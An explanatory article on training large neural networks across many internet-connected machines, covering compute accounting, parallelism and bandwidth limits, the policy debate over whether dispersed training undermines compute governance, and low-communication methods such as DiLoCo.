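# Decentralised and volunteer training of large neural networks, and what it means for compute governance

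## How large models are trained, and why governments watch computing power

Decentralised training means training one large neural network on computers that belong to many owners and communicate over the internet. Companies normally train such networks in one or a few data centres, where very fast cables connect thousands of identical chips. Many proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence would have regulators find these large computing sites, ask what runs in them and apply rules to the largest jobs. If scattered machines could do the same work, regulators would have far less to inspect. Whether scattered machines can do it depends mostly on how much data they have to exchange during training.

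### The training loop

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, a great many times.

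*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers, each of which passes its output, called activations, to the next. A score called the loss measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual next tokens. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimiser then uses the gradients to shift every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The next batch is run with the updated parameters, so no step can properly begin until the previous one has finished.

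Recent language models are trained in batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a model on about 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which works out to well over 200,000 training steps.

A single chip can train only a small model. By Hugging Face's count, a common set-up needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, not counting activations, while an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has 80. One chip would also be too slow. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one data-centre chip would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The estimate is deliberately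 rough, but the models that worry regulators are hundreds of times larger.

### Counting the arithmetic

"Compute" is the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set it out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, explains the six. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs two calculations of about the same size, one for the gradients of the parameters and one for the gradients of the activations, so it adds four. The estimate leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically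 came to less than a tenth of the total in the models that the GPT-3 paper covers.

For example, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines spread over several continents. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, about 630 times as much.

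The formula needs a correction for a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks ("experts") and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. For these models, N should count only the parameters active for a given token, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) does in its estimates. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10²⁴, about an eighteenth as much. All 671 billion parameters must still fit in memory.

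The 6ND formula does not depend on where the chips are or how fast they exchange data. Chips spread across a thousand homes and chips in one data centre perform the same amount of computation, C, if they train the same model on the same tokens. Most compute rules count this quantity, but the difficulty of distributing a training run lies almost entirely in communication between chips, which the formula omits.

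### Three ways to split a training run

Data parallelism is the simplest method. Every node (a participant's machine, or a tightly linked group of machines) holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. Before the optimiser step, the nodes average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. Each parameter has one gradient, so the message is as big as the model. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small model with 128 million parameters on eight chips. At two bytes per gradient, each chip enters every exchange with 256 megabytes. In a common scheme that passes chunks of the gradients round a ring, each of *p* chips sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times that amount, or 448 megabytes with eight chips. The amount each node sends therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but it stays below twice the size of the original message however many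 nodes join.

Pipeline parallelism is for models too big for one node. Each node takes a run of consecutive layers, so GPT-3's 96 layers could be split across eight chips, with twelve on each. Nodes send activations to the next node on the forward pass and the gradients of those activations back on the backward pass. In the same small example, that means 32 sequences × 1,024 tokens × 768 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 50 megabytes in each direction. This is less than 256 megabytes, but it happens for every mini-batch, and the example has sixteen mini-batches in a full batch, so about 1.6 gigabytes cross each boundary per optimiser step. The comparison shifts in favour of pipeline parallelism for larger models, because activations grow with the width of a layer and the amount of text, while parameter gradients grow with the whole parameter count. A slow link also leaves chips further along the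 pipeline idle, because a stage can't start until its input arrives. Engineers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into small pieces and feeding them through in succession, which keeps more stages busy but moves just as much data.

In expert parallelism, which applies to mixtures of experts, each device hosts some of the experts. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes how the devices send every token's activations to the devices that host its chosen experts, then collect the results. According to *Piper* (2026), a device with *b* sequences of *s* tokens, with each token going to *k* experts, dispatches *bsk* token-vectors, minus the few whose experts it hosts itself, and receives the same number back. With the dimensions of the small example and two experts per token, each device sends up to 100 megabytes and receives the same amount back in every layer that has experts. The destinations also change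 with the text, so nobody can plan the traffic precisely in advance.

A fourth method, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic inside a single layer. In Avesani and colleagues' example, it requires exchanging 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds of the forward pass. Engineers keep it inside one server wherever they can. Big data-centre runs combine it with the other methods, but *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that projects that train across the internet rely mainly on data and pipeline parallelism.

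### The gap in bandwidth

Rahman reports that links between servers in a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more. According to Dong and colleagues, Nvidia's NVLink connection carries 500 gigabytes (4,000 gigabits) per second inside a server, while connections between the pooled machines of researchers and volunteers carry under 10 gigabits per second. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed, less than a six-thousandth of the speed between data-centre servers.

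The table shows how long it takes to send one set of gradients one way at those speeds, assuming two bytes per parameter and a perfect connection.

| Link | Speed | 128 million parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a server (NVLink) | 500 gigabytes/s | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | 400 gigabits/s | 5 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Pooled community machines, upper end | 10 gigabits/s | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds |
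| Home upload | 60 megabits/s | 34 seconds | 44 minutes |

Epoch AI also does the reverse calculation, estimating how large a model plain data parallelism could train over a home connection. If participants accept ten minutes per exchange, a connection of 60 megabits per second can move 36,000 megabits in that time. Half of that is used for sending and half for receiving, which leaves 18,000 megabits for one set of gradients, or about 560 million gradients at 32 bits each. Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion.

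Even ten minutes per exchange is too long. DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, so a run of that length would spend about four and a half years on exchanges alone. For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the same problem as wasted hardware. If a batch takes four seconds to process and a minute to synchronise over the internet, the chips work 6.25% of the time.

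These calculations assume a naive method in which the nodes synchronise after every batch, send each gradient at full precision and do no useful work in the meantime. Researchers have since relaxed all three assumptions with considerable success, so the 600-million figure is best read as the starting point for their work rather than a limit on what the internet can carry.

### Volunteer computing before AI

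Home computers had done serious scientific work long before this. SETI@home, launched in 1999, divided recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope into batches and sent them to volunteers, whose machines searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Folding@home followed in 2000 with simulations of how proteins fold, and during the COVID-19 pandemic its network was faster than the largest supercomputer of the day. *GPT@home*, a history by Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised training infrastructure, explains that SETI@home was easy to distribute because volunteers never needed to communicate with one another and the project could review each batch separately. A slow connection delayed only one result, and if someone switched off their computer, the project could send that batch to somebody else. Ordinary neural network training can't be split into independent pieces like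 this, because every node needs the gradients from all the others before it can take the next step, so one slow node holds up the rest. For that reason, Kryś and colleagues warn against treating Folding@home's raw FLOP count as a measure of what volunteers could train.

### Distributed, decentralised and volunteer training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy writing often conflates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, and Kryś and colleagues suggest the main reason was that it is hard to get enough electrical power in one place. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates the work. Their example is INTELLECT-1.

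The second definition is too strict for its own example, INTELLECT-1, because a company organised that run. Kryś and colleagues also concede that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised when they wrote. "Little or no central coordination" describes the actual projects better. Volunteer training means decentralised runs in which individuals lend their own machines, whether or not they are paid.

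Many writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, as Kryś and colleagues note, so readers have to check what each paper means. Dong and colleagues call both arrangements decentralised, and divide them into "organizational" and "community-driven" kinds. Epoch AI calls training by companies like Microsoft and Google "decentralized", though on the stricter usage it is distributed. Rahman's "distributed training" concerns a single developer who hides a run by spreading it across many small sites connected by consumer-grade internet. That developer uses the techniques of a volunteer network, so readers can't rely on the label alone to tell who controls a run. The two arrangements use almost entirely the same techniques. For a government, the practical difference is whether there is a company at the centre to question, fine or order to stop.

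### Why compute became a target of governance

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to oversee or restrict AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, is the classic statement of the case for it. The report starts from the observation that more training compute has reliably produced more capable models. The compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. A regulator who wants to know where the next powerful model will come from could reasonably start by looking for the chips.

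Chips are also easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are visible. The report's example is a machine with 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts. The data centres that house such machines cover the area of several football fields, cost up to billions of dollars, and need permits and a power supply. Data centres have grown since, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest had about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Rahman thinks nobody can hide a frontier data centre, given satellite images and monitoring of the power grid.

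Whoever holds a chip can also refuse to let others use it or cut off a current user, and a chip that one person is using is not available to another. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips also come with published specifications, so an inspector can count them and work out what they could train, which nobody can do with talent.

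The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A government with influence over these three companies can restrict most of the world's AI hardware before it is sold, roughly as the United States did in October 2022 with its export controls on chips bound for China.

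Sastry and colleagues argue for watching training as well as harmful use because a finished model is very hard to track. People can copy, leak or steal it, and running one copy takes comparatively little hardware. Training requires an enormous amount of compute at once, so an outsider has the best chance of noticing a developer's work at that stage.

The report describes several weak points in monitoring computing power. Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing, and most large data centres mainly do ordinary computing. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability every year. Some specialised models already need little compute. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10²³ operations.

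The 2024 paper also listed decentralised training, though it described a massive run on linked gaming chips as "currently technically infeasible". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres as "increasingly fragile". Of the arguments above, dispersal most weakens the one about visibility, because a few servers in an office draw no unusual power and don't stand out in satellite images. It also makes a run's total FLOP harder to add up when no single party sees all of it. The servers still need chips, and if these are advanced AI chips, they mostly came from the same few factories.

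## The main views on whether decentralised training defeats compute oversight

Dispersed servers are harder to notice but still need advanced chips, and writers on AI policy disagree about what follows. Some expect dispersed training to defeat any oversight based on compute. Others think it will stay too far behind the largest developers to matter much before 2030. Several governance researchers see a gap in the current rules that better rules could close or at least narrow. The people building decentralised networks want them to succeed because they fear that a handful of companies will otherwise control the technology.

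The distinction between distributed and decentralised training matters here, because an argument that works for one can fail for the other.

### Dispersed training will defeat oversight

Soon after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate the largest AI models in 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that rules based on the amount of compute used in training would not last. He already disliked such thresholds for reasons unrelated to decentralised training. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small companies every year. If lawmakers raise it to exempt them, it misses capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train them with less compute. Ball's example was GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its launch, models with 8 billion parameters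 matched it on key benchmarks. A threshold on training compute also doesn't capture the gains that OpenAI's o1 makes by spending longer reasoning about a question.

Decentralised training gives people who dislike the rules a way round them. Ball considered "know your customer" rules, which would require data centres to identify the people training large models on their machines. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so the proposals covered only those who use a lot of compute. Ball objected that an evader who knows the published cut-off knows exactly how small to make each piece of the job.

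Ball hedged this claim a good deal. By "decentralized" he meant one developer using several data centres, and he thought it unlikely that training would ever resemble Folding@home. He also did not know whether a run could span sites with different owners or mix different types of chip. INTELLECT-1 has since shown that different owners can contribute to one run, at least for a model of 10 billion parameters, and Rahman cites experiments that mixed chip types without harming the model. Ball's expectation of progress has held up well. He based it on the fact that almost everyone in the field stood to gain: large companies short of electricity, startups and universities short of chips, and Chinese developers under export controls.

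Ball concluded that governments should assume they do not control AI, and build institutions that can cope with it. If they try to control it anyway, he expects something like the war on drugs, with development moving out of sight and officials left with less influence than before. Most of his case against thresholds would stand even if nobody trained models over the internet, so the essay is better as a critique of thresholds than as evidence about dispersed training.

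Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar forecast but did not draw Ball's conclusion about policy. Clark (2025) wrote that decentralised training would "alter the political economy of superintelligence", because much AI policy assumes that very few organisations can gather enough compute to train powerful systems. He also predicted a decentralised training run for a model of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. That month, Epoch AI reported that the startup Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion parameters this way.

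Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has a broader objection. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a label for the latest uses of computing devices, networks, data and software, which depend on one another across borders, and not a separate thing that governments could regulate. Governing AI would therefore mean controlling chip production, the internet, cloud companies, data and software together, and no state has authority over all of them. In his view, attempts to do so would also restrict free expression and competition far outside AI.

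*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* links Mueller's argument to dispersed training. It quotes Mueller as calling AI compute "just distributed computing". If that is right, a government that wants to control AI compute needs total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Its author, Samar Ansari, favours compute governance but calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Ansari writes that if dispersed training keeps growing, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

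*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's view that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The group argued that rival states would not trust one another to stop, that each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that complying states could not force a powerful one to stop. It added that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide".

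This is a good argument against rules that fail if anyone escapes them, such as a worldwide pause, but a weaker one against rules that can tolerate some evasion. Tax enforcement, for example, can work even though the authorities do not see every transaction. The claim that AI compute is ordinary computing is also much more accurate for networks and software than for advanced AI chips, which only a few companies can make.

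### It will stay too far behind the frontier

The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called these fears overstated in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, published in March 2025 by the AI policy publication Transformer. They argued that spreading a run over many sites does not change who can pay for the sites. Only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even when the compute came from several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. Cloud companies already record who rents large amounts of compute, and they could share those records to catch a customer who split a job among them. A developer building in secret would also have to lay a great deal of fibre-optic cable between its sites, and construction on that scale is easy to see.

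That argument concerns companies with data centres. The publication Transformer cited Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who considered frontier training on ordinary computers over the internet almost impossible because the connections are too slow and unreliable.

Nine months later Jaime Sevilla, also of Epoch AI, made a similar forecast for a different reason. After a review of more than 100 papers on decentralised training by Sevilla's team, Sevilla concluded that a frontier-scale run over the internet was probably feasible and that bandwidth would not be the limit any time soon, but doubted that decentralised projects would have enough chips. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models. Their compute was growing faster, but even if both trends held, they would not catch up until about 2031. Frontier companies are unlikely to contribute, because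 they can afford data centres that use chips more efficiently, so decentralised training would be left to smaller companies. Methods that save bandwidth also make training somewhat less effective, so even with the same compute, a decentralised model would be worse than a centralised one.

This view now depends mainly on the supply of chips, and much less on slow connections than it did in early 2025. The point about fibre-optic cable has weakened for the same reason. Rahman models training over connections of 100 megabits per second, which a household can buy without anyone laying new cable. Heim and Pilz's point about ownership does not depend on the cable and is still strong.

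However, a model can trail the frontier and still exceed a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate that Rahman uses for GPT-4, a model from 2023, is 2.1 × 10²⁵. A network that could only repeat GPT-4 would be years behind but still over the threshold. Sevilla accepts a version of this argument. He expects decentralised runs not to trail very far behind, and says that they limit which models a government can regulate if its enforcement relies on finding large data centres.

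Transformer also ended by warning that if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of development, companies will find it easier to disperse their work, and may no longer need the large buildings and cables that make them easy to monitor. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the score it receives for each attempt. Chips doing this need to exchange updates less often than in pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Erdil stressed how little anyone knew about this at the time. Prime Intellect has since coordinated more than 800 nodes to help train a model of 32 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI.

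### It opens a gap that better rules could narrow

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI would be good or bad overall, but they describe three ways it could weaken oversight. One is compute structuring, their term for the evasion that worried Ball, in which a developer splits a training run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers so that no single job attracts attention. Methods that need little communication make this much more practical, although Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

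They also expect capable models to spread more widely. People who want a model without restrictions now mostly depend on companies that publish their models' weights (the trained parameters). If those companies stop publishing weights, decentralised networks could become another source.

The remaining problem is shutting a model down. Publishing weights makes this harder, but anyone who wants to run a large model for many users still needs specialised hardware, usually in a data centre, and a government can approach that hardware's owner. A true peer-to-peer network, in which participants coordinate without a central server, would have no obvious owner to approach. Some developers aim to build one.

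Kryś and colleagues think compute still matters. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and chip controls to remain useful, because the new methods change how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need, and large companies can adopt any technique that works. They also allow that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models lag far enough behind and society builds good defences in the meantime.

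Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict international limits on AI, is more alarmed. Rahman built a simulator to test whether a rich developer could evade such limits. The simulations suggest that dispersed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule. At the European threshold, over an ordinary broadband connection, a dispersed run would cost about three times as much as a centralised one, and the penalty grows with scale. Companies have no reason to pay that today, but Rahman thinks some might if regulation became their main constraint.

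The exact prices are uncertain because Rahman estimated the main efficiency losses from experiments with no more than 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Rahman considers the overall conclusion robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain, which seems fair.

Rahman's proposed remedy is to combine chip registries with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts more weight on safeguards inside the chips. The safeguards that an international treaty would most need would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. The total, five and a half to eight years, is uncomfortably close to the decade in which Ansari thinks frontier runs could become undetectable.

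Against Mueller, Ansari argues that oversight does not need total control. A safeguard is useful if it makes cheating less attractive than complying, or if a state that tampers with its chips leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Mueller could reply that a register of nearly every advanced chip, backed by inspectors and paid informants, looks a lot like the surveillance he predicted. Whether that much surveillance is acceptable is a political question that experiments with distributed training cannot settle.

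### It is desirable because it counters concentrated power

Alexander Long, of the startup Pluralis Research, makes the fullest argument for decentralised training in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He expects the rising cost of frontier models to leave a few companies and states in control of them. He does not think published weights will prevent this, because he expects companies to stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. He proposes an alternative called Protocol Learning, in which people contribute their machines to a training run and receive a share of the finished model in proportion to the work they did. Anyone who wants to use the model has to obtain access rights from its owners.

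Long thinks payment is essential, because volunteers have never supplied enough computing power. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would have hundreds of times the capacity of Folding@home at its peak. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much power as those chips would draw. The comparison has to be in watts because Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point arithmetic. It shows that money can attract an enormous amount of hardware to a shared network, but not that it can attract hardware suitable for training, because mining machines can't train a neural network.

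Long's scheme would split a model's weights among the network's members so that no group could ever assemble a usable copy, which means the model would not be open in the usual sense. The split is necessary because a competitor who could copy the weights could serve the model more cheaply from a data centre, and the contributors would earn nothing. Long also presents the split as a safety feature, since nobody could privately retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and changes would need the agreement of many participants.

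Long expects three other benefits. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model without building their own data centres. Rival developers would have less reason to race, because pooling their compute would get them a better model than working alone. The training data and methods would be public, which he thinks would remove the risk of hidden flaws that a company has planted or overlooked. That last claim is too strong. Public data would help outsiders examine a model, but a network open to strangers also gives saboteurs a new way to tamper with it, as Long acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

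Long acknowledges the main danger, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". A company can cut the power to its servers, but a decentralised model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online, and those participants lose income if they leave. In an emergency, outsiders might be able to ruin a training run by joining it and submitting bad work, but this gets harder as the network gets better at detecting cheating. Long accepts that governments might then have to physically disrupt the communication lines. He still judges that decentralisation lowers the overall risk, though he offers no measurement to support this.

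Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* makes a shorter and more combative case for Psyche, the startup's training network. Nous objects that large companies build systems around their own idea of "alignment" while a great deal of computing power worldwide sits idle. Psyche coordinates its participants through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and Nous advertises the result as "censorship-resistant". A regulator trying to halt a dangerous training run would have to overcome that resistance.

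Nous and Pluralis both have money at stake. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that startups in this area had raised about $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million for Nous and $7.6 million for Pluralis. Readers can check the companies' technical results, but have more reason to be sceptical of their forecasts about how many people will join.

The case for decentralisation need not depend on those forecasts. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, a policy research group, published a survey of alternatives to concentrated AI, based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training were still concentrated, but that working alternatives existed everywhere else. The projects themselves wrote three of the case studies, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, which makes the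 finding that frontier training is still concentrated more credible. The Center argues that the alternatives are worth having even if they don't match the frontier. Kryś and colleagues mention a benefit that would not require a frontier model either. People could let a model learn from private data, such as recordings from their cars, without handing the data over to a company.

### Which of these claims can be true together

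Ball and Long could both be right. If large numbers of people can train powerful models together, thresholds designed for a few companies will work badly, as Ball suspects, and power will be less concentrated, as Long hopes. Someone who accepts their forecast can still think the outcome would be a disaster. Kryś and colleagues, for instance, cite Long's own account of the No-Off Problem as a reason for concern.

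Epoch AI's forecast is also compatible with Rahman's. Sevilla asks how much compute small companies and individuals could gather by pooling their machines, while Rahman imagines one wealthy developer buying the chips and hiding them. Evidence that volunteers will not supply enough chips therefore doesn't lessen the concern about Rahman's developer, who doesn't need volunteers. Likewise, an effective chip registry might catch that developer but do little about thousands of people who each lawfully own a gaming computer.

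Other claims do conflict. Long expects paid networks to gather more compute than any company, while Sevilla does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Mueller thinks effective control of AI compute would require controlling computing in general, but Rahman thinks tracking advanced chips would cover most of the problem. Long agrees with Kryś and colleagues that a decentralised model would be hard to switch off, but Long thinks wider ownership outweighs this, and Kryś and colleagues leave that question open.

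### The facts in dispute

Five factual questions lie behind these disagreements.

Long's July 2024 post *Decentralized Training Looms* called it a myth that training cannot work over slow links. He cited a 1.3-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained over 200-megabit-per-second connections at about half the normal speed. Erdil disagreed about frontier models, and Sevilla has since taken a view closer to Long's. The remaining doubt is how much quality a model loses when thousands of nodes take part, which nobody has tried.

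Each home computer would hold only a piece of a frontier model, and any of them might drop out during training. Long points out that a single layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. His December 2024 paper was more cautious. It listed five things a large volunteer network would need to do: tolerate slow links, divide the model between machines, let members come and go, protect against saboteurs and use a mixture of hardware. No existing system did all five. Epoch AI regards unreliable machines as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

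Once a network pays for work, some people will submit fake work. Long found no practical way to prove that a participant had done the calculations for a frontier model. He suggested that participants put down a deposit that they would lose if a spot check caught them cheating. Nous Research says practical verification is still an open problem. Sevilla nevertheless doubts that problems of trust will stop large runs.

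Enough chips exist for a large decentralised training run. Epoch AI estimates that even the largest data centre holds less than 2% of the world's AI compute. Analysts disagree about how many owners would lend or rent their chips to a shared run when they could use them for something else.

Views differ on whether a government could find or stop a dispersed training run. Heim and Pilz thought monitoring would be fairly easy because so few companies own enough chips. Rahman thinks watching internet traffic would probably fail but tracking chips could work. The answer also depends on who is behind the run. Nous publishes live statistics on its training runs and invites the public to join them, so an official could easily find one but struggle to shut it down. A company training in secret would be much harder to find, but investigators could order it to stop once they had identified it.

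## Training over slow links by synchronising rarely

A company with enough money can avoid slow links by laying its own cable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. After every batch, the sites could exchange full gradients for a model of 72 trillion parameters in about a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

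People who pool machines over the ordinary internet have slow links, so they need to limit the time chips spend waiting for data. They can synchronise less often, shrink each message, or send it while the chips keep computing.

### Local SGD and why copies drift apart

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a model's parameters using gradients from randomly drawn batches of data. In local SGD, every node starts from the same parameters, takes several steps on its own data without contacting the others, and then averages its parameters with theirs. If the nodes take H steps between averages, they communicate 1/H as often as they would if they averaged after every step.

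*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) recounts that McMahan and colleagues proposed this in 2017 so that many mobile phones could train a shared model while each kept its owner's data private. Sebastian Stich's *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) studied it as a way to reduce communication and proved that it converges, meaning that the parameters settle on a solution. Such a proof does not guarantee as good a model for the same compute. Ortiz and colleagues tried local SGD on a large image-recognition task in 2021 and concluded that it struggled at scale. Results got worse with 16 or more copies, even with as few as eight steps between averages.

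In local SGD, the copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations. Ordinary data parallelism averages the nodes' gradients before each update, so the peculiarities of each node's text mostly cancel out. In local SGD, each copy is updated using only its own node's text. From the second step on, the nodes compute their gradients at different parameters, and the gap between the copies can widen with every further step. When the nodes average their copies, they get parameters that none of them had reached, and training a single model on all the data would probably have produced a different result.

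*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports that the changes made by different copies were almost at right angles to one another in most of the model. If M such changes all have length R, their sum has length R√M, so their average has length R/√M. With 8 copies, averaging therefore loses about two thirds of the distance each copy travels, and with 10,000 copies it would lose 99%.

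### DiLoCo, step by step

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) is the version of local SGD that made rare synchronisation practical for language models. One round goes like this:

1. Every node copies the current shared parameters, θ.
2. Each node trains its copy for H "inner" steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, and ends up with parameters θᵢ.
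3. Each node works out its pseudo-gradient, which is the total change it has made since the last synchronisation: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them to get Δ.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. The next round starts from there.

The outer step is

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm),

where m is a running total of past rounds, β sets how quickly old rounds fade and α is the size of the step. With β = 0 and α = 1, this is just averaging the copies. With β above zero, a movement that the copies make round after round builds up in m, while movements that keep changing direction tend to cancel. This is called Nesterov momentum, and Douillard and colleagues got the best results from it, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.7. Plain averaging did poorly.

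A pseudo-gradient is as big as an ordinary gradient, so the whole saving comes from sending it rarely. In the main experiment, the nodes synchronised every 500 steps (H = 500). Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued for 64,000 more with eight nodes. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, was 15.02 for eight nodes running DiLoCo and 15.30 for eight nodes that synchronised at every step.

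The comparison slightly favours DiLoCo because both eight-node runs processed eight times as much text per step as the original model. When Douillard and colleagues instead used the same amount of text for eight times as many small updates, perplexity fell to 14.72. DiLoCo took much less time than that run but reached a higher perplexity with the same compute.

The method also tolerated infrequent synchronisation and lost messages. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly dropping half of all messages raised it by 2.1%. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, so it remained unclear whether these results would hold for models large enough to be useful.

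Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, extended the tests to models with 10 billion parameters, synchronising every 30 steps. With two copies of the model, DiLoCo slightly beat ordinary data parallelism at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. With four copies, it was 0.29% worse at the largest size. Longer gaps between synchronisations raised the loss, but by less for larger models. However, the Decoupled DiLoCo team cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism.

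Synchronising rarely does not reduce bandwidth needs enough for a home connection. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing half the time while training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 1.7 gigabits per second, which is about 190 times less but still 28 times the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

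### Making each message smaller

Quantisation means writing each number with fewer bits. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values and a 2-bit number only four, so the receiver gets a much cruder version of the update. INTELLECT-1 sent its pseudo-gradients at 8 bits. Decoupled DiLoCo tested lower precision on a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16 bits, four bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%, which ruined the model.

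Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Used alone, it would lose small changes every round. With error feedback, each node keeps a buffer of everything it has not yet sent and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small but persistent change eventually grows large enough to send.

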